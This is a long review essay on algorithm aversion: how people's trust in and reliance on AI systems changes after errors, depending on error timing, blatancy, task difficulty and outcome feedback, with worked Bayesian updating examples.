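"Algorithm aversion" can mean that people choose not to use an algorithm that would serve them better. It can also mean that people lose more trust in an algorithm after it errs, and reduce their use of it more, than they would with a human. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) define the term in the second way in *To err is human, not algorithmic*. Dietvorst and colleagues tested the first claim directly. Their evidence for the second is weaker because their human and their model never made the same mistakes.

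Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, measured how much people used advice from humans and from automation in a forecasting experiment. They found no general preference for human advisers. After a piece of bad advice, however, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. This supports the second claim with a measure that allows partial reliance, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues forced an all-or-nothing choice.

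In his dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018), Prahl reports that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and that the difference was larger when the automation had replaced a human adviser. People may therefore be less patient with an AI system that takes over a colleague's invoices than with one that does work nobody did before.

Some of this harshness may depend on what people regard as normal. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to read about a test of college admissions. Depending on the version, either an admissions officer or a computer algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 former students who had never graduated. The researchers also varied which of the two they described as the convention, meaning the usual method for the past ten years, the most widely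 used one and essential to the system. Participants rated the mistake on a six-point scale that combined seriousness and concern.

| The conventional method | Rating when the algorithm erred | Rating when the officer erred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

When the algorithm was the conventional method, the gap shrank by more than half, mostly because participants judged the officer more harshly. Their ratings of the algorithm hardly changed. Across two studies with 1,199 participants in total, Tariq and colleagues found a stronger effect on recommendations for future use, where participants could even turn against the human who erred. But the participants were judging a story and had nothing at stake. They had also read that the system depended on the conventional method, which is a fair reason to keep that method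 despite its errors.

People often favor algorithms over humans before they see any errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments and found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, compares this result with the aversion studies and asks how to reconcile them. Timing explains much of the difference, because the control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, which had not seen the model err, also had more confidence in the model than in the human.

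Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, as participants did in most of the aversion studies. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise noticed that people seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger rather than themselves, though they caution that this compares separate experiments.

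### Mistakes that anyone can see

Users may also respond differently to different kinds of mistakes, which the studies above do not distinguish. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, describes four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make such a mistake. They avoided it less after equally wrong answers that were harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a large language model in a reasoning task.

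In those two experiments, participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. If that holds up, the GPS example is misleading, because the driver might be just as slow to forgive a passenger who sent her down an obviously wrong road. A further experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study, which the abstract does not name, and the results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how similar the reactions to the person and the algorithm were. The finding also conflicts with the larger drop that Prahl and Van Swol found for automation.

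The idea fits a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants rated the model better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes. Someone who believes that will be more surprised by an obvious mistake from the model than from a person, and a surprising result should change her estimate more. People could therefore use the same rule to judge both and still lower their estimate of the model more.

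The part of the finding about hard-to-spot mistakes is troubling for calibration. If two systems have the same error rate, the one that makes plausible errors will keep more users than the one that makes absurd errors. A manager who sees that a system approved a three-million-dollar invoice for office chairs will probably stop delegating to it, although an error that large is also the easiest to catch. A system that is often wrong by a believable amount is more dangerous to her, and she is less likely to stop using it.

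### Errors on easy and hard tasks

A mistake can also look bad because the task was simple. Judging a human worker this way is sound. Suppose that a strong pupil fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak pupil 20% of the time, and that they fail a hard problem 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. Failing the easy problem multiplies the odds that the pupil is weak by ten, while failing the hard one multiplies them by only 1.5.

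Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI systems, where it may not hold, a tendency they call human projection. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, 414 mathematics problems from international school tests. It solved 82% and the average person solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Its failure on a problem that people found easy therefore revealed no more about its overall ability than its failure on a hard one.

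The researchers then asked 809 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a certain hard problem, showed them how it had done on a different problem, and asked for the estimate again. People lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem, and raised them more after a success on a hard one. The regression results imply that the difference between an easy problem that 9% of people got wrong and a hard one that 77% got wrong was about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 points for successes. A separate group that judged a human solver also lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem, but by about 11 points, so people seem to have only partly judged ChatGPT as they would a human.

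Studies of other systems have found similar results. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people distrust object detectors that miss things in images that look easy, and underestimate how reliable those detectors are. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which people predicted performance on one task from performance on another. Their predictions were good for humans but poor for language models.

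Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a working chatbot that answers parents' questions on a website about pregnancy and child-rearing. This experiment is the closest of these studies to ordinary use of AI. Dewey is usually helpful but sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. The researchers collected pairs of such answers that parents had rated equally useless, but in each pair one misreading was more understandable than the other. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but it is a more understandable mistake.

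Of the current or expecting parents, 451 saw the understandable failures and 454 saw the baffling ones. Each parent then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. After the understandable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after the baffling ones. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) actually used it. With so few users, the result on use is fragile, but the result on choice is reasonably firm. The parents saw only failures, so their low opinion of Dewey came partly from an unrepresentative sample.

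Projection can also lead people to delegate too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 decisions to give a mathematics problem either to a human or to an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a conversational style, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Apparently, its success on problems that people find hard convinced them that it must be good at easy ones too.

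The preregistered study *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) found less sensitivity to task difficulty. In the study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams.

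Each participant bid for a chance to use the tool, naming the most she would pay. The tool would earn her $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer then drew a random price, and if her bid was at least that high, she paid that price and used the tool. She did best by bidding what the chance was worth to her, because with a lower bid she could miss a price worth paying, and with a higher one she could end up paying too much. The bids therefore measure demand in small steps, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues could only count how many people chose each option.

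Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors clearly reduced demand, but only gradually. Each further error lowered the bid by about 1.5 cents, compared with 5 cents if participants had simply expected the success rate they had just seen. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a reaction that weak implies that their starting expectation carried as much weight as about 23 observed tasks. This figure is rough because bids may also reflect caution about losing money and participants' doubts about their own prompts, but there was no sign of a collapse after a single failure. The experiment had no human alternative, so it did not test whether people would have forgiven a person more.

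The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference to the bids, which averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Difficulty did affect participants' answers to a questionnaire on how useful they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

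These results conflict less with those of Dreyfuss and Raux than they first appear to. With a prize of $0.50, a drop of 5 percentage points in the expected success rate is worth about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents, so their study may have missed a drop of that size. The participants who saw five errors on the simplest diagrams also saw the tool succeed on all the complex ones. If people find success on a hard task especially impressive, as Dreyfuss and Raux report, those successes would have offset much of the effect of the errors. In ordinary use, the successes may come too late, because a cautious user would start with simple tasks and can see the system fail at them before she sees what it does well.

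### Which part of the original claim survives

There is good evidence for the first claim, that seeing a forecaster make errors leads some people to pass it over even when it would serve them better. Four controlled comparisons with real money at stake, including one large replication, support it, and later studies of chatbots and diagram tools also found that errors reduce demand. However, the effect is moderate, and much of the loss of confidence was a justified correction of expectations that had been too high.

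It is less certain that people judge machines' errors more harshly than human ones. Prahl and Van Swol support this claim, but the gap narrows when people think of the algorithm as the normal way to do the job, and it may largely disappear when a person's mistake is just as blatant. Who made an error probably matters less than what it suggests about the rest of their work. An AI system that fails in ways no competent person would is therefore at a disadvantage, however good its average performance.

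## Experiments on early and late errors

Suppose an AI system handles 40 invoices and gets two wrong. If both errors come on the first day, the office manager may give up on the system before seeing how well it performs. If both come on the last day, the 38 successes may make her more forgiving or more disappointed. To find out how much the order matters, researchers show every participant the same successes and failures and vary only the sequence.

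Every group has to see the same number of errors, because additional errors reduce demand, as in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues. If the group with early errors also saw more errors, either the timing or the number could explain its lower trust. With equal totals, the Beta-Bernoulli rule predicts the same final estimate for every order. A difference at the end therefore suggests that people gave some outcomes more weight because of when they occurred.

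The prediction applies only to the end of the session. Someone who sees the failures first has good reason for low trust during most of the session, so her average trust will be lower even if her final trust is the same as everyone else's. But Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) warn in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that measuring trust only at the end hides changes along the way and can bias the results toward whatever people saw first or last.

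### Experts and novices judging insect labels

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether first impressions depend on how much users know about the subject. They analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about insects. Everyone reviewed 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a label from a simulated classifier and a map of the image regions that supposedly led to it. The classifier labelled 19 photographs correctly and 21 wrongly. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

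An unbiased learner gives a useful comparison. If she started with the manager's expectation (p = 0.8 and S = 10) and recognised every error, the Beta-Bernoulli rule would give these estimates of the classifier's accuracy:

| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Average of all eight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels first | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Wrong labels first | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

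Among the experienced participants, those who saw correct labels first reported higher trust on average, though it fell as the errors came in. For those who saw wrong labels first, trust started low and rose only slightly. Nourani and colleagues conclude that experts adjust their trust after a good first impression but stay distrustful after a bad one. Their two main comparisons can't establish this, because the unbiased learner produces the same pattern. Her average is much higher when correct labels come first. Between the first and last rating, her estimate falls from 0.87 to 0.54 in that order but barely changes in the other (0.53 to 0.54).

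The participants' estimates of accuracy at the end are better evidence. By then all participants had seen the same 40 labels, but the experienced ones gave different estimates depending on the order in which they had seen them. Order explains about 12% of the variation in these estimates that the other factors leave unexplained (calculated from the paper's test statistics). For a trust questionnaire given at the same point, the figure is only about 3%, which could be due to chance.

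The participants' comments also suggest that trust was slow to recover. Of the 27 experienced people who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 said their trust had risen, although the classifier had just been right 19 times in a row. Eleven said they did not trust it at all, and five said their trust had fallen. One of the 27 noticed that accuracy had improved a lot but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". When the order was reversed, 21 of 28 said their trust had started high and then dropped.

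Still, a classifier that gets more than half its labels wrong deserves distrust. The experiment shows that some experts misjudged how its performance had changed, but it doesn't show that a bad start would discourage them from using a good system. The extreme sequences also make the result harder to interpret, because a system that goes from always wrong to always right looks as if somebody has repaired it. A sensible user would then give recent results more weight, which makes it more surprising that so few of the experts gained trust.

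Whether the errors came early or late made no significant difference to the novices. In both conditions, they trusted the classifier more than the experts did and overestimated its accuracy. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, so they had to notice the errors themselves. Someone who can't tell a metalmark butterfly from a brown argus would find either name plausible. She would notice few errors, so early ones wouldn't give her a bad first impression. Nourani and colleagues accept that novices might form first impressions just as experts do if they could recognise the errors.

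The same person can be an expert in one task and a novice in another. An office manager will spot a wrong supplier on an invoice, but if the system's first translations of contracts into a language she doesn't read are just as bad, she may happily keep delegating them. Her first impression depends on the errors she can detect, which may be a small part of the errors the system makes.

Nourani and other colleagues later studied anchoring, the tendency to settle on an early estimate and adjust it too little. Two reviews, *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), report that the researchers again found a strong influence of first impressions. *Why do explanations fail?* also mentions controlling what kinds of predictions new users see first as a possible remedy.

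### Errors that users can check

The evidence that first impressions last is mixed for work that users can check themselves. *Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches, each for a home that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent and a minimum length of stay. Each search offered twelve homes, only one of which met all the requirements, and finding it earned a £0.25 bonus. Participants could search by hand or ask an AI system for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements before submitting it.

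In each of the three sessions, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong. The researchers used all eight possible sequences, with 24 to 26 people in each. Among people who had only one good session, average trust over the three sessions was significantly higher when the good session came first than when it came last. When people had two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. Tolmeijer and colleagues take the result for one good session as evidence that first impressions matter. But an average over three sessions has the same flaw as the average over eight ratings, because even an unbiased learner who starts with a good session has higher trust for longer.

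Their records of what people did allow a fairer comparison. At the start of the third session, four of the eight groups had had one good session and one bad one. About 29 of the 50 people whose good session came first (58%) asked the system for help with the next home, compared with about 34 of the 52 whose good session came second (65%). Before anyone saw advice, the shares were almost equal, at 70% and 69%. The later difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what a lasting first impression would produce, though with groups of this size the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

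People who had one bad session followed by two good ones gained trust in each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that these users may have thought the system was learning. Among participants who received only bad advice, the share who asked for help fell from 54% in their first search to 29% in their last.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after an error, whether early or late, and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues suggest that good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

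In two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a substantial early error again reduced reliance on a predictive algorithm more than a late one did, but this time the early error's large effect persisted, while the late error's was temporary. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, however, timing no longer had a significant effect. Perhaps people who can adjust a forecast keep looking at it after an error and so see it improve, while people who can only accept or reject it are more likely to reject it.

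Reacting less to a late error is not necessarily a bias. Given her starting expectation, a failure on the first task lowers the manager's estimate by 7.3 percentage points, while a failure after twelve successes lowers it by only 4 points, from 90.9% to 87%. The rule does not explain why people would still differ after seeing equally good results. It can therefore explain the quick recovery that Kahr and colleagues found, but not the persistent drop in *When Algorithms Err*.

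### When the last error hurts most

Late errors can appear more damaging when researchers measure trust immediately afterwards. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI system's verdict on each. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, others social media moderators looking for content harmful to children. The system either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point in between. The mistake was severe for some groups and mild for others. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

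Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity mattered more when the error came last, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one. Timing and its interaction with severity each accounted for about 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. But the tests behind these figures include people who saw no error, so they partly measure the difference between seeing an error and seeing none. Among people who saw exactly one error, timing still had a significant effect, but its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

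Freel and colleagues attribute the result to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight. The effect appeared mainly in the military scenario. The significant comparisons they list for that scenario are between a severe error at the end and either mild errors or no error. None is with an equally severe error at the start, so the evidence that the error's timing lowered the score is weaker than it might appear from the low score of 2.72.

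The participants also had different amounts of time to recover. Those whose error came first saw thirteen correct verdicts after it before rating the system, while those whose error came last saw none. One participant who saw the error first described a change from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool". If trust dips after any error and then recovers within a few cases, as Kahr and colleagues found, a rating at the end will show the dip only when the error is late, so the two experiments can both be right. Similarly, an office manager whose boss asked about the system just after it had paid a bill twice might judge it more harshly than she would a week later.

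Studies of robots also conflict. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task harmed trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors at the beginning did. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite Desai's 2013 experiment as evidence that early unreliability has the greater effect. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier experiment that placed periods of poor performance at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched between control modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. However, their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This complicates research on delegation, because a person who steers badly may lose trust in a robot that performed well.

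### The first failure and the habit of checking

An early failure can also help, because people who know a system can fail have a reason to check it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated control room for a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which participants could check by opening the relevant readings. In the most automated version, the aid also carried out the repair once the participant confirmed.

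In the second of their two experiments, 88 engineering students worked with the most automated version. It gave some students five correct diagnoses in a row and others 20 before giving a wrong one. Half of the students had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start, while for the other half this was the first failure. The experiment compares people who know from experience that the aid can fail with people who don't. It does not isolate the effect of order, because the students with the early failure saw one more failure than the others.

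Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis from the aid raises trust, so people check less, and as long as the aid works, they suffer no harm from this and check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and leads people to check more, and this effect was much stronger than that of good experience. The paper also summarises earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept diagnoses without a proper check.

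Opening the readings did not always help students catch the aid's errors. In the first experiment, 18 of the 56 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Anyone judging these 11 students by their clicks alone would think they were careful, but after a run of correct diagnoses they had come to open the readings without paying attention to them.

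Showing new users some failures on purpose might therefore keep them alert. Nourani and colleagues suggest presenting both correct and incorrect examples at the start, so that experts don't judge a system by an unlucky sample. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried something similar by having 234 people critically evaluate an AI system's performance in a debugging exercise. They hoped this would make people's reliance more appropriate, but people just relied on the system less. The researchers think this may be because people saw the system's weaknesses early. Confirming that would require a group that saw the same weaknesses later.

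### Telling the explanations apart

Anchoring could explain why an early error has a lasting effect. People form an estimate from the first outcomes and then adjust it too little, even though they see all the later ones. They may also interpret later results in light of the first ones, as the experts may have done when they said their trust had fallen while the classifier improved.

A late error could hurt trust because it contradicts the strong expectation formed over a long run of successes. But under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, each success reduces how much a later error lowers the manager's estimate. If she instead moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, a failure on the first task lowers it by 16 percentage points, and a failure after twelve successes lowers it by about 20. Updating this way also makes the effect of an early error fade as new outcomes come in.

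Reduced sampling, the cause of the hot stove effect, can't explain an order effect when everyone has to look at every result.

To separate these explanations, researchers could combine early or late errors with free or compulsory use. Half of the participants would see every result, and the others could decide when to consult the system. Everyone would learn after each result whether the system had been right, so that novices could notice errors too. After the early or late errors, all groups would continue with the same long series of tasks, and the researchers would measure trust and reliance throughout. The explanations predict different results:

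| Explanation | Just after an error | At the end of the shared series |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early error has more effect | The group with early errors trusts less, even if it saw every result |
| Surprise | An error has more effect after a longer run of successes | The groups have become alike |
| Reduced sampling | No particular difference | The group with early errors trusts less only if people could stop using the system |

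Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Nourani and colleagues made everyone view all 40 of the classifier's labels. Their experts still estimated its accuracy differently, which favours anchoring, unless people who had given up on the classifier stopped paying attention. A few questions about the later labels would have tested that. Tolmeijer and colleagues let people choose whether to ask for advice, so reduced sampling was possible, but many kept asking after a bad session. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end, so they could not tell a brief reaction from a lasting one.

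The shared series would also have to last much longer than most of these sessions. Nourani's participants finished in about 20 minutes and Freel's in about 14, while Manzey's groups worked for up to two hours. Tolmeijer's participants had their last session four days after the first, but by then each had completed only six searches, as many tasks as someone who uses an AI system at work may do in a morning.

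## Experiments with many rounds of advice

An office manager who has handled thirty invoices with an AI system has had thirty chances to learn how good it is. Whether she learns anything depends partly on outcome feedback, or information on whether the system's answers were correct. She gets some when a supplier complains about a wrong payment, but she may never get any when she asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable. Several recent experiments had people make repeated decisions, with or without outcome feedback, to test whether their reliance came to match the system's accuracy.

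### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four such experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and said how sure they were of each answer. Most of the questions were about physics, probability and logic, and they were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% right. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

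In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. Every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, so participants who ended up with its answer had changed their minds. The table shows how many did.

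| Experiment | The fifth question | Outcome feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One she had answered confidently and correctly | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One she had answered confidently and correctly | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

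People who received feedback followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference when people received no feedback. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, 89% of participants changed their minds to follow an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students, so in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. They found the same pattern.

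The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't mean that people preferred the unhelpful adviser. Experiment 3 had eight groups of 39 to 61 people, because half of the participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. With groups that small, the true difference could be moderately large in either direction. The nearly identical figures from Experiment 2 are better evidence that the record had no effect.

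The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% of people with a helpful adviser who followed the advice therefore gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Relying on the adviser's record was still reasonable. They had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four, and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

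The 61% in Experiment 1 looks worse, because those participants had seen the adviser fail every time and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Whether they were foolish to follow it depends on what they expected at the start. By the Beta-Bernoulli rule, someone who begins at 0.8 with the weight of ten observed tasks still expects the adviser to be right 57% of the time after four failures, which is better than a coin toss on a question she knows nothing about. With the weight of only two tasks, her estimate falls to 27%, and she should do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Following the adviser reduced accuracy on the fifth question only slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, because the adviser was right on that question for about half of the participants.

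Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was correct and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But those who had resisted the unhelpful adviser's false claims were no less likely to follow it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A manager might likewise correct a payment that looked odd without counting it as one of the system's errors.

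Conversation made the adviser more persuasive, but it was not necessary for learning. When people received feedback, the one-line hint, which only named an answer, changed the minds of 25% of those who had seen it succeed and 6% of those who had seen it fail. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

How far these results extend to everyday use is uncertain. The participants in the first three experiments were students who were not paid for correct answers, and each had only five conversations in a single session. Chatbots used at work are also not usually instructed to defend wrong answers. People may change their minds more readily about factual puzzles involving balloons and billiard balls than about their own work.

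### Reliance that starts high

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues found little evidence that people start cautiously and rely on a system more as it gives correct answers. They recruited adults online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser, always with feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% adopted the model's answer and 50% adopted the human's. After four correct answers, 90% adopted the model's answer, an increase that could be due to chance. After two correct answers and two wrong ones, 55% did. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than build it up.

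Adoption may still have built up slightly. The comparison between 83% and 90% is not quite fair, because the model argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, adoption rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and the evidence for a rise is modest (p = 0.041).

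The high starting point may partly reflect trust that grew slowly before the experiment began. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who had the model recognised it as an AI, and many of them had probably used chatbots before. The model's arguments also contributed to it. Its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who often knew little about the question and sometimes invented facts even when they were defending the truth. A participant who gave in to a detailed argument in the first conversation did not necessarily trust the adviser who made it.

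Studies over several days also find that the largest changes come early. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón, Kausel and Reyes (2022) report that people penalised inaccurate algorithms heavily at first, but their use of the advice settled over the following days. The Beta-Bernoulli rule predicts roughly this pattern. But Chacón and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate algorithm is more likely to get a bad reputation than an equally inaccurate human, which the rule alone doesn't explain.

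The pattern may depend on who uses the algorithm. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, 427 people forecast exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days with advice. Engineers used an inaccurate algorithm less and less, and their trend differed from the other participants'. Since the algorithm was inaccurate, this decline could be a sensible correction rather than aversion.

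### What people report after each outcome

Whether people follow advice is only a rough guide to what they believe about the adviser, so Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants about their beliefs directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 US participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on ten problems in each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions.

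On each problem, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, so people who stopped delegating kept seeing how the AI performed. This removes the cause of the hot stove effect. After each of the 7,200 problems, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

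To judge whether participants moved the slider far enough, the researchers had to know how firmly participants held their starting expectations. Before each task, they asked each participant what she would believe after one correct answer from the AI and after one wrong answer. If she starts at 70% and says she would go up to 73% or down to 63%, the Beta-Bernoulli rule gives her starting expectation the same weight as nine observed tasks. The rule then determines how far she should move the slider at each later step. When a participant's answers gave no usable figure, the researchers usually assumed a weight of ten.

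On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The slope was 0.494, where 1 means reports moved exactly as the rule requires and 0 means they didn't move at all.

An average of one half can arise if everyone takes a half-sized step after every outcome, or if people take a full step after some outcomes and none after others. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the slider stayed exactly where it was after 67.3% of the outcomes. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, very close to what the rule requires. This slope leaves out every occasion on which someone failed to react, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners.

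Participants may leave a report unchanged even when their belief has shifted slightly. Suppose a participant's starting expectation carries the weight of ten problems and, after nine problems, her estimate stands at 70%. One more correct answer should raise it by 1.5 points. If she thinks in steps of five or ten, she will leave the slider at 70 despite being slightly more confident. She may also be tired of moving it or think the change is too small to report. Consistent with this, participants changed their reports more often when the outcome was far from what they had expected. They also did so more often in the first three problems of a task (36% to 37% of the time) than later (about 29% to 33%), when each outcome should change the estimate less.

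Rounding is unlikely to explain all of it. Some participants never moved the slider within a task, in any of the 30 problems. At the end of a task, their reports were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, although both groups had started about 30 points away. The outcomes they saw were just as surprising as those the others saw. Rounding to steps of five or ten can't account for an error that large, so these people either didn't learn or didn't bother to report what they had learned. Their delegation choices might show which, but the reanalysis does not model reports and choices together.

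In the original analysis, participants were more likely to let the AI answer the next problem when they reported believing it was more accurate. The role of self-confidence is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the abstract, confident people delegated less than others with the same belief about the AI. According to the introduction, confidence did not predict delegation once the researchers accounted for that belief.

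### From one task to the next

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of a task, her starting belief in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 85% accurate, while another finishes the grammar problems believing it is 40% accurate. If both then move to travel planning with the same assistant, the first person would, by this estimate, start about 14 to 18 points higher than the second.

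Biswas and colleagues debatably treat a complete reset as the rational response to a new task. A user who has never seen an AI system plan a trip can reasonably learn something from how it corrects grammar, since a system that is poor at one thing may be poor at others. The right amount of carry-over depends on how strongly the system's success rates on different tasks are correlated. In this experiment, carry-over was bound to mislead because each level of accuracy occurred only once. Someone who had just finished the task with the best AI could only meet a worse one next, but had no way of knowing that.

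This carry-over may affect which tasks people delegate next. After a good month with invoices, a manager may confidently hand over payroll without any evidence that the system handles payroll well. A manager who first tried the system on contract translations and found a bad mistake may never give it invoices, even if it would have handled them well. The carry-over was only partial, though, so a few outcomes in the new task could correct a manager's expectations if she saw them.

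Failures can also affect how people treat unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues summarise an experiment by Richardson and others in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, which the researchers call a "one bad apple" effect. Biswas and colleagues also describe a study by Manoli and others in which people watched either an AI or a human behave harmfully. Distrust spread more strongly from the AI to AI systems in general than from the human to other humans. If this happens outside the laboratory, someone who gives up on one product after a bad start may also be slow to try a better one.

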